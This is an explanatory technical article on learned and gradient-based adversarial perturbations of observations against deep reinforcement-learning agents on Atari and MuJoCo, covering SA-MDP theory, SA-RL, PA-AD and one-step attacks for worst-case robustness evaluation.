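# Learned adversarial perturbations of observations in deep reinforcement learning: SA-RL and PA-AD

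## How an agent is attacked through its observations

SA-RL and PA-AD attack a trained reinforcement-learning agent by making small changes to what it observes. Each method trains a second agent, which receives the negative of the first agent's reward and learns by trial and error which changes do the most harm. The attack does not alter the environment. A walking robot, for example, keeps the same body and walks on the same floor, but receives slightly false readings of its own posture. Researchers use the two methods mainly to estimate an agent's worst-case reward, which ordinary testing does not reveal, and also to train agents that cope better with false readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced SA-RL, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD.

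SA-RL and PA-AD are both evasion attacks, meaning they begin after the agent has finished training. The agent under attack is called the victim, and its policy stays fixed throughout.

### The agent and its task

An agent might control a simulated two-legged walker that has to move forward without falling. At every time step, the agent receives a list of numbers describing the body's posture and speed, and responds with a torque for each joint. A physics simulator then computes how the body moves and the reward for that step. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that the next state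 depends only on the current state and action.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting for the walker, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The value function is the return to expect from a given starting state under a given policy:

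$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The theory of these attacks uses value functions, but the published result tables report the undiscounted total reward per episode, averaged over a number of episodes. This average is called the natural reward when there is no attack and the attacked reward when there is one. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one walker had a natural reward of 4472, averaged over 50 episodes. For a given victim, a lower attacked reward means a stronger attack.

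Sun and colleagues attacked victim agents trained with three algorithms. A DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that would follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a network to output a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value, which is used as a baseline for judging the actions. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts the policy directly, but clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

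In their experiments, the DQN and A2C victims play Atari video games, and the PPO victims control bodies in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for the walker. Atari agents observe images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), each observation consists of the last four frames of the game, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The agent then chooses one of at most 18 joystick moves. Observations in MuJoCo are far shorter: 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper, 17 for the walker (Walker2d) and for HalfCheetah, and 111 for the four-legged Ant. The actions are continuous, since each torque can take any value within a range. The difference in observation size matters because a learned adversary that outputs a complete perturbation must choose 17 numbers per step on the walker and tens of thousands on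 an Atari game.

### True state and perturbed observation

Let $s$ be the walker's true state. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces $s$ with a perturbed observation $\nu(s)$ at each time step. The victim treats $\nu(s)$ as the true state and draws an action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The simulator applies that action to the body in state $s$, then computes the reward and the next true state from $s$ and the action. If the perturbation changes the reading of a knee angle, the victim may apply a torque suited to a posture the walker is not in, and the walker may stumble.

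The adversary also works under a restriction. For every state there is a perturbation set $B(s)$ of permitted observations, usually a small neighbourhood of $s$, and $\nu(s)$ must lie inside it. An adversary without such a limit could replace every observation with nonsense, and the problem would become trivial. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added $B$ to the ingredients of an ordinary MDP and named the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP: the tuple $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. Fix a victim $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$, and write $V_{\nu}(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under that attack. It is an average over the victim's possible actions $a$ and the next states $s'$ they lead to:

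$$V_{\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma V_{\nu}(s') + R(s,a,s')\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot|\nu(s)), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)$$

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy with a single alteration. The perturbed observation $\nu(s)$ appears inside the policy and nowhere else, while the transition function and the reward still contain the true $s$. The optimal adversary $\nu^*$ for a given victim is the one within $B$ that makes this value as low as possible from every state. (Readers who go to the PA-AD paper will find the adversary under the letter $h$, and $\nu$ in use for something else.)

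The 2020 analysis assumes that the adversary depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Many attacks fit this assumption because they compute the perturbation from the current state and a network with fixed weights. Such an adversary can still take later effects into account. It cannot push the walker directly, but a false reading can make the agent choose a bad torque, which puts the body into a worse posture where the next false reading may do more damage. Most of the difference between attacks that need little computation and learned attacks comes from whether they exploit these later effects.

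A toy task from the same paper shows how large the gap between natural and attacked value can be. It has three states and two actions, staying put and moving on to the next state. The agent earns 1 for leaving the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The best policy leaves the first state and then stays put, which is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from any starting state. An adversary that can present any state as any other shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, so it stays, and the first state when it is in the second or third, so it moves on. None of these actions earns a reward, so the policy's value drops from 100 to 0 in every state.

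The policy in this example fails because it relies completely on an observation that an adversary controls. The example contains no neural network, so the fragility of neural networks cannot be the cause. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 whatever the adversary does, because the coin does not depend on the observation. A policy that always stays has a value of 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first. Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove that an SA-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no policy that is best from every state. This makes defences harder to design, but it does not hinder the attacker, who only has to find the worst perturbations for one fixed victim.

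Several related problems have similar names, and both papers by Zhang and colleagues distinguish between them. Work on robust MDPs changes the dynamics, such as the mass of a limb or the friction of the floor, while the agent still receives correct readings. In an action attack, the policy observes the true state, but the attacker alters the torque before it reaches the joints. A hostile opponent in a two-player game can change the true state, for example by getting in the walker's way. Poisoning corrupts the rewards or the data during training. Ordinary sensor noise follows fixed probabilities, and no attacker chooses it. "Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to several of these problems, so a robustness claim in an abstract may concern floor friction and not apply to false readings.

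### The budget and its units

In most of the experiments on SA-RL and PA-AD the perturbation set is a box around the true state:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon\}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the adversary may shift all 17 of the walker's readings at once, each by up to 0.05. The budget resets at every time step, and there is no separate limit on the total over an episode.

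Perturbation budgets on MuJoCo tasks are easy to misread because their units are not radians or metres per second. The 2021 SA-RL experiments used 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and Sun and colleagues kept the same values. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues apply the norm to normalised states. For victims trained with DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control, they divide the states by standard deviations calculated from data that an ordinary agent collected without an adversary. For PPO they say only that the states are normalised and clipped to between −10 and 10. If the PPO scaling works the same way, which seems likely, a budget of 0.05 is a twentieth of a reading's standard deviation during normal walking. Applying 0.05 to raw joint angles would therefore be a different test, and the resulting rewards would not be comparable with the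 published ones.

Budgets also differ between tasks. In the 2020 DDPG experiments, they ranged from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm. The adversary could therefore move each Reacher reading by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which may not count as a small perturbation.

In the Atari experiments, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The 2020 paper used a budget of exactly one level. In their main tests on undefended Atari agents, Sun and colleagues used budgets from 0.0002 to 0.002, except for an A2C agent playing Seaquest, where the budget was 0.005, slightly more than one level. The smallest budget is about a twentieth of a level, and an 8-bit image file can't store such a small change because rounding to whole levels removes it. Huang and colleagues had already pointed out in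 2017 that, with a budget of 0.001, the attacked and original images are identical after conversion to 8 bits, although the attack still harms the agent. An attack that small therefore has to be added inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted to decimal numbers.

Limiting the perturbation to a box is a convention, and other limits produce different attacks. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all changes (the l1 norm), which lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. In Pong, this produced a fake ball below the real one. For the same nominal $\epsilon$, this attack lowered scores the most, but a person could notice it.

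### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's network, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients: how the output would change with a small change in each input. The simplest use of them is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Suppose for a moment that the function under attack were linear, $g(x) = w^{\top}x$. If no coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and that raises $g$ by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 28,224 pixels, a great many minute contributions add up. A neural network is not linear, but FGSM treats it as if it were in the neighbourhood of the current input, and uses the perturbation

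$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ the observation, $y$ the network's output, and $J$ a loss that grows as the network moves away from its preferred action. Huang and colleagues set $J$ to the cross-entropy between the victim's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its probability on the victim's top choice. They assumed that a well-trained agent's top choice is a good one, so pushing the agent away from it should reduce reward. A DQN's choice of action stays the same under most tiny changes to the input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack on a DQN, they therefore converted its value estimates into probabilities.

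Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one large one, recomputing the gradient after each step and projecting the result back into $B(s)$ if it falls outside. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used 10 steps against their Atari agents and 50 against the most robust of them. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of $\epsilon/10$ each against robustly trained Atari agents. Without the projection, those 30 steps could move the observation three times as far as the budget allows. All of an attack's steps happen within a single time step of the game. PGD searches the box around the current state more thoroughly than FGSM does, but on its own it takes no more account of later time steps.

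A black-box attacker has no access to the victim's network, so in 2017 Huang and colleagues trained a separate agent on the same game, computed FGSM perturbations against that agent, and fed them to the victim. They tested this with an attacker who knew the victim's training algorithm and architecture but not its random starting weights, and with one who did not know the algorithm either. The perturbations worked in both cases, but were less effective when the attacker knew less.

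SA-RL is also black-box, but it doesn't need a stand-in for the victim. The attacker repeatedly runs the victim under trial perturbations and uses the resulting rewards to improve the adversary, treating the victim as part of the adversary's environment. PA-AD is white-box because one of its two parts uses the victim's gradients. Neither method requires the transition function $p$. The attacker in the PA-AD paper knows the victim's policy and can observe states, actions and rewards, but has no model of the environment's dynamics.

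All these attackers see the true state at every step, while the victim does not. Assuming that a real intruder could do this and also rewrite every observation is a strong assumption, and it is one of the standing objections to this threat model. The assumption is much easier to defend when the attacker is the agent's own developer. Sun and colleagues make this point about white-box access, since someone who evaluates or retrains their own agent already has its network. The developer usually also has the simulator, which gives access to the true state.

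### How the methods came about, and what their names mean

By 2013 researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* applied the idea to trained agents in February 2017, and *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) counts it among the first demonstrations of such attacks. Huang and colleagues tested agents from three training algorithms on four Atari games, and in many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Other groups soon developed attacks that perturbed observations only at selected moments, or that used the victim's own value estimates to pick a harmful action. The field still lacked a definition of the worst case by which to judge these attacks. A low score under FGSM proved that an agent was fragile, but a high score was little evidence of robustness, since a better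 attack might have existed.

The paper that introduced the SA-MDP in 2020 supplied the definition, along with new attacks that need less computation and a family of defences, but it did not train an adversary to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues did that in 2021. They called their attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because the theory guarantees an optimal adversary only for an exact solution, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is an approximation. Sun and colleagues coined the name SA-RL later that year as a convenient label for the method they were trying to beat. They first circulated their own paper, on PA-AD, in 2021 and presented it as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, so some authors date PA-AD to 2021 and others to 2022.

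SA-RL is an attack, while SA-PPO and SA-DQN are defences despite their similar names. The two defences use ordinary PPO and DQN training with an added term that penalises changes in the policy's output under small perturbations.

| Name | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | Decision problem with an adversary on the observations | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
| SA-PPO, SA-DDPG, SA-DQN | Defences: training with an added penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
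| SA-RL, or the "optimal" attack | Attack: an adversary trained end to end | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| ATLA | Defence: alternating training of agent and SA-RL adversary | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) | Attack: a learned director and a gradient-based actor | Sun and colleagues, 2021 |
| PA-ATLA | Defence: alternating training of agent and PA-AD adversary | Sun and colleagues, 2021 |

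In a results table, then, a row marked SA-PPO and a column marked SA-RL meet at the attacked reward of a defended agent.

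## One-step attacks as a first measurement

Training an adversary against a single Atari agent takes millions of game frames, so it makes sense to start an evaluation with one-step attacks, which optimise each perturbation separately and don't plan for later steps. The victim's reward under any adversary that stays within the budget is an upper limit on its worst-case reward. If an attack reduces the walker's reward to 1,500, the optimal adversary would reduce it at least that far, apart from sampling error. An evaluator can therefore run several attacks on the same victim and keep the lowest result, as Zhang and colleagues did with five attacks in 2020. However, one-step attacks give no lower limit, and a simple two-step task shows how they can miss the worst case even when each perturbation is optimal by the attack's own criterion.

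### Random noise

The simplest attack uses no knowledge of the victim at all. Sun and colleagues draw a vector $z$ from a standard normal distribution and present the victim with

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z)$$

In effect, the random attack moves each coordinate up or down by the full budget with equal probability. It serves mostly as a control, and its strength depends heavily on the size of the observation. For a linear function with $n$ weights of equal size $|w|$, FGSM changes the output by $\epsilon n|w|$. Random signs largely cancel, so the typical change is only $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,|w|$. FGSM is therefore stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 4 for the walker's 17 readings and 168 for the 28,224 pixels of an Atari observation. Neural networks are not linear, but the estimate fits the results of Sun and colleagues, in which random noise barely reduced the reward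 of most Atari agents and reduced the walker's by about a third.

### MinBest: away from the preferred action

MinBest is the name Sun and colleagues give to the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. It lowers the probability of $a^+$, the action that the victim prefers in the true state:

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \pi(a^+|\hat{s})$$

The PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues ran against DQN agents pursues the same objective in $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$.

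In 2020 a version with momentum followed from Korkmaz, in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*. Momentum carries part of each step's direction over into the next, which steadies the search when successive gradients disagree. The Nesterov variant computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, at the place where momentum alone would take it. In the notation of Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with small changes, one iteration is

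$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla J(s_k + \mu v_k, a^+)}{\|\nabla J(s_k + \mu v_k, a^+)\|_1}, \qquad s_{k+1} = s_k + \alpha\frac{v_{k+1}}{\|v_{k+1}\|_2}$$

Here $J$ is the MinBest loss, $\mu$ sets how much momentum to keep, and $\alpha$ is the step length. As with PGD, the attacker then projects the result back into $B(s)$.

Sun and colleagues ran MinBest with momentum for 10 iterations at $\mu = 0.5$, but ran plain MinBest for only one FGSM step, so their comparison mixes the effect of momentum with that of nine extra steps. They also tried $\mu$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 and saw only minor differences. Since 0.01 is hardly any momentum, the extra steps probably account for most of the gain.

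MinBest needs a finite list of actions. A walker's torques are continuous, so the attacker can't usefully lower the probability of any single torque, and a torque very close to the preferred one would move the body in almost the same way.

### MinQ: towards the worst action

MinBest leaves open which action replaces the preferred one. If a game has two joystick moves with the same effect, swapping one for the other costs the victim nothing. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, made this objection and proposed pushing the victim towards its worst action instead. They define the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. A DQN's estimates are Q-values, and DDPG trains a separate network for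 them, called the critic. MinQ looks for the observation that minimises the expected Q-value of the victim's response:

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Pattanaik and colleagues tested several ways of searching for such an observation. Their "naive" attack adds random noise to the true state many times and checks which action the victim would take each time. It keeps the noise that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Their gradient attack computes a single gradient of a loss that falls as the worst action becomes more probable. It then tries several random distances along that direction and again keeps the result with the lowest Q-value. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the gradient attack did the most damage. Even the naive attack did more than the attack of Huang and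 colleagues, which doesn't check the Q-values of the resulting actions. Random search can work on these tasks because the observations consist of only a few numbers, but it would be far less promising with thousands of pixels.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the gradient used by Pattanaik and colleagues, who had differentiated $Q(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$, in which the perturbed observation appears twice. Part of that gradient describes how the return would change if the walker really were in the posture $\hat{s}$, but the attack does not change its posture. The attack should instead lower $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, the value of taking, in the true state, the action that the policy chooses from the perturbed observation. Zhang and colleagues reported that the corrected attack was more successful.

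The corrected attack still depends on the critic. If the Q-values are inaccurate after training, or change erratically between neighbouring actions, their gradient doesn't help the attacker find a harmful perturbation. PPO and A2C don't learn Q-values, only an estimate of $V(s)$. Lowering $V(\hat{s})$ is a poor substitute because it finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, which need not make the agent act badly. A reading that makes the walker appear to be tipping over may cause only a small correction, which does little harm if the walker is upright. Zhang and colleagues found that this substitute typically did not work well on PPO agents.

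### Robust Sarsa: a new critic for the attack

Robust Sarsa, or RS, removes the dependence on the victim's critic. Zhang and colleagues run the fixed victim without an attack, record what happens, and train a new Q-network on the records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action, and the initials of these five items give the standard Sarsa algorithm its name. The network minimises

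$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second penalises large changes in the estimate when the action changes slightly, where $B(a_i)$ is a small box around the recorded action. Without this penalty, the network may predict a sharp drop in return for a tiny change in torque that makes no real difference, which would mislead the attacker. During training, Zhang and colleagues gradually widen the box from zero. They bound the inner maximum with convex relaxation, which computes a guaranteed upper limit on a network's output over a set of inputs. The finished Q-network then replaces the critic in the corrected MinQ attack.

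The penalty usually makes the attack stronger. In the 2020 tests, the attack reduced an undefended Hopper agent's reward to 779 with the penalty and 2757 without it, but on Humanoid, a larger simulated body, the version without the penalty did more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the strongest attack, while Sun and colleagues trained 30 Q-networks and reported the best result. Robust Sarsa therefore takes the most computation of these attacks, although it plans no further ahead than the others. In some tests it has done more damage than SA-RL.

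### MaxDiff: the largest change in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no Q-values, the maximal action difference attack, or MAD. Sun and colleagues call it MaxDiff. It looks for the observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

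A PPO policy for the walker typically draws its torques from a normal distribution with a mean $m(s)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that is the same in every state. The objective then reduces to maximising

$$\big(m(\hat{s})-m(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(m(\hat{s})-m(s)\big)$$

This is the squared change in the average torque, relative to the victim's randomness. The expression is zero at the true state $s$ and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient search that starts exactly at $s$ never moves, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps.

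The attack is based on a theorem from their 2020 paper. Under the optimal adversary, the victim's loss in value is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$. (For discrete actions, total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.) The constant is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign. The theorem guarantees that a victim whose behaviour hardly changes will lose little. It does not guarantee that a large change in behaviour is harmful, which is what an attacker would need. The guarantee is also very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while no two values can differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore gives no information unless the total variation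 distance is below about 0.01.

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent attack of the same kind. The attack replaces the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less, and starts from a slightly randomised observation to avoid the zero gradient. On three simulated driving tasks, it lowered the reward of undefended agents more than seven other gradient attacks did, but the comparison included neither SA-RL nor PA-AD. The paper also found the Bhattacharyya distance more effective than the KL divergence on one task. If the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix, this advantage is hard to explain, because the Bhattacharyya distance is then exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, and a search that uses only the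 gradient's sign would take identical steps with either. The difference would have to come from policies whose randomness varies with the observation, or from chance variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues also combined MaxDiff with Robust Sarsa by minimising a weighted sum of the two objectives. They tried several weights and reported the lowest reward that any of them produced.

### Which attack fits which victim

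| Attack | What it needs | Where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No knowledge of the victim | Applies everywhere |
| MinBest, with or without momentum | Gradients of the victim's policy | Continuous actions |
| MinQ | Gradients of the policy, and the Q-values from the victim's training | Victims without Q-values, such as PPO and A2C |
| Robust Sarsa | Gradients of the policy, and recorded episodes for training a Q-network | Discrete actions, in its published form |
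| MaxDiff (MAD) | Gradients of the policy | Deterministic policies, unless the attacker first turns their output into probabilities |

For DQN victims, Sun and colleagues do this with a softmax of the Q-values.

An evaluator who can query the victim but has no access to its network can still use the gradient attacks. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training a second policy to imitate the victim's responses, computing the perturbation on that policy, and adding it to the victim's observations. Errors in the imitation can weaken the attack, so a high reward for the victim under this attack is especially poor evidence of robustness.

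*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) also varied the timing of the attack. According to Pattanaik and colleagues, its attack perturbed the observation only when the victim's value estimate exceeded a threshold, which meant the victim had more to lose. The perturbation still came from an FGSM-style step.

### A task in which the attacks miss the worst case

An example task has two decisions and no discounting. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to state $s_2$ without a reward, and $a_2$ ends the episode with a reward of 5. In $s_2$, $a_1$ gives a reward of 10 and $a_2$ gives 0, and the episode ends either way. The victim picks $a_1$ with probability 0.7 in both states. By perturbing the observation, the attacker can shift this probability up or down by as much as 0.2 in $s_1$ and 0.4 in $s_2$, though never above 1.

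Without an attack, $s_2$ is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, and the whole task is worth $0.7 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 5 = 6.4$. The attacker has these options, among others:

| Attack | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Raise $a_1$ in $s_1$ only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Lower $a_1$ in both states | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
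| Raise $a_1$ in $s_1$, lower it in $s_2$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

The optimal adversary achieves 3.2. It makes the victim more likely to enter $s_2$, where the adversary can do more damage. Raising $a_1$ in $s_1$ would help the victim if the attack stopped there, so it benefits the adversary only because of the later perturbation.

MinBest gives 4.0. The preferred action is $a_1$ in both states, so the attack lowers its probability in both. Momentum changes how the attacker searches for the perturbation but not the objective, so the result is the same.

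MinQ also ends up at 4.0, but its mistake is less obvious because Q-values do include later rewards. In $s_1$ the Q-value of $a_1$ is 7 and that of $a_2$ is 5, so MinQ pushes the victim towards $a_2$. But the 7 is what the victim would earn in $s_2$ without an attack there. Under attack it would earn only 3, which makes $a_1$ the worse action for the victim in $s_1$. A more accurate critic wouldn't help, since 7 is the correct value for a victim left alone after the first step. The same error affects Robust Sarsa, which learns its Q-values from episodes without an attack. It was published for continuous actions, but its objective applied to this task would also give 4.0.

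When total variation measures the change, both directions in $s_1$ tie under MaxDiff, because moving the probability from 0.7 to either 0.5 or 0.9 changes it by 0.2 and rewards do not enter the calculation. In $s_2$, MaxDiff lowers the probability of $a_1$, because a drop of 0.4 is larger than the greatest possible rise of 0.3. The final result is therefore 4.0 or 3.2, depending on how the attacker's software breaks the tie in $s_1$.

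The KL divergence, which the implementations use, breaks the tie in $s_1$ in favour of the rise to 0.9 (0.154, against 0.082 for the drop to 0.5), which is the right direction only by luck. In $s_2$ the KL divergence grows without limit as the probability of $a_2$ approaches zero, so the attack would push the victim towards always choosing $a_1$, which gives a reward of 10. The expected reward would rise to nearly $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 9.5$, so the victim would do better than without the attack.

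The example works because the reward for leaving early lies between two values of $s_2$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$, let $r_3$ be the reward for ending the episode in $s_1$, and let $\beta$ be the victim's probability of choosing $a_1$ in $s_2$, which the attacker can lower by $\delta$. The critic-based attacks push in the wrong direction in $s_1$ when

$$(\beta-\delta)\,r_1 + (1-\beta+\delta)\,r_2 \;<\; r_3 \;<\; \beta r_1 + (1-\beta)\,r_2$$

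With the numbers above, this is $3 < 5 < 7$. The right-hand inequality makes entering $s_2$ look better than leaving, and the left-hand one makes it worse once the attacker is active there. (The corresponding condition in the appendix of the PA-AD paper has $r_2$ in one place where $r_1$ belongs.)

The budget matters as well. If the attacker could lower $a_1$ by only 0.1 in $s_2$, that state would still be worth 6 under attack, more than the 5 for leaving, so lowering $a_1$ in both states would be optimal. For the same victim and task, a one-step attack can therefore find the worst case at a small budget and miss it at a larger one.

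### What the lemmas prove

Sun and colleagues use small tasks of this kind to prove four lemmas. Lemma 25 states that, for some task and victim, no solution to the MinBest objective is an optimal adversary. Lemmas 26, 27 and 28, which cover MaxWorst, MinQ and MaxDiff respectively, are weaker. Each states that, for some task and victim, at least one solution to the objective is not optimal. An attacker using one of these three objectives might still find an optimal solution, as MaxDiff does above when the tie breaks the right way.

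MaxWorst is an attack that maximises the probability of the single worst action. It is closely related to MinQ and is equivalent to it when there are only two actions. With three actions, MaxWorst can miss the most damaging attack even in a single step. Suppose the actions have values of 10, 5 and 0, and the attacker can move 0.2 of probability to the action worth 0. Taking it from the action worth 10 lowers the victim's expected value by 2, while taking it from the action worth 5 lowers it by only 1. MaxWorst treats both as equally good because its objective depends only on the probability of the worst action.

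All four lemmas are existence results. In the proofs, Sun and colleagues choose the rewards and the attacker's possible shifts to produce a failure. This shows that no general guarantee is possible for these attacks. Experiments are needed to measure how often, and by how much, the attacks fall short against networks trained to play Atari games or control walking robots.

The lemmas also assume that the attacker solves each one-step problem exactly. In practice, a gradient search may stop short of the best perturbation. More steps can reduce that error, but the objective still covers only one step. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, the rewards fell no further. This is some evidence that 10 steps were enough for the MinBest objective, but an adversary that plans ahead might still have done more damage.

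## Training an adversary end to end: SA-RL

MinQ fails on the two-step task because it values $s_2$ as if the attack stopped before that state. An attacker who plans ahead needs the value of each state under continued attack. SA-RL estimates these values by training the adversary as a reinforcement learning agent.

### The adversary's decision problem

Once the walker's controller has been trained, its response to a given observation no longer changes, so the victim and the simulator together act as one larger simulator. The victim turns each observation into torques, the physics engine turns the torques into movement, and the larger simulator returns the next true state and a reward. An adversary that chooses the observations therefore faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the perturbed observations $\hat{s}$, and its reward is the negative of the victim's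 reward.

Lemma 1 in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the formulas. If the adversary presents $\hat{s}$ in state $s$, the probability of each next state is

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$$

The adversary's expected reward, for any $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$, is

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\,\frac{\sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)}$$

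The second formula contains a fraction because several actions may lead to the same next state and earn different rewards. It weights each action's reward by the probability that the victim took that action, given the next state. Suppose the victim picks one of two actions with equal probability. The first leads to $s'$ half of the time and then earns 3, while the second always leads to $s'$ and earns nothing. If the next state is $s'$, the victim took the first action with probability 1/3, so its expected reward was 1 and the adversary's is −1. In practice the attacker doesn't have to evaluate this formula, because it can run the victim, record each reward and reverse its sign, and these records average out to $\hat{R}$.

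In the lemma, the adversary may choose any observation at all, but one outside $B(s)$ earns it a large negative constant $C$. The 2020 proof by Zhang and colleagues specifies how large. Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the victim's lowest and highest possible rewards in one step. An adversary that breaks the rule once receives $C$, and after that it can gain at most $-r_{\min}$ per step. An adversary that never breaks the rule gets at least $-r_{\max}$ per step. Breaking the rule is therefore never worthwhile if

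$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\min} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ has to be below −100.

The merged problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard theory applies. Under mild conditions, there is an optimal adversary that is the worst for the agent from every starting state. It doesn't need to randomise, so it can use one fixed false observation per state.

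### The value of a state under the worst attack

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper describes how to compute the victim's value under the optimal adversary. Start with any guess $V$ for the values of all states, and improve it with the Bellman operator

$$(\mathscr{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each state, the operator computes the victim's expected return after each permitted observation and takes the minimum. The victim's value function under the optimal adversary is the fixed point of this operator.

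On the two-step task, the operator avoids MinQ's mistake. In $s_2$, the worst permitted shift gives the victim 3. In $s_1$, the operator compares the 5 for leaving with this 3 instead of the unattacked 7. It therefore raises the probability of $a_1$ to 0.9, which gives $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.2$, the true worst case.

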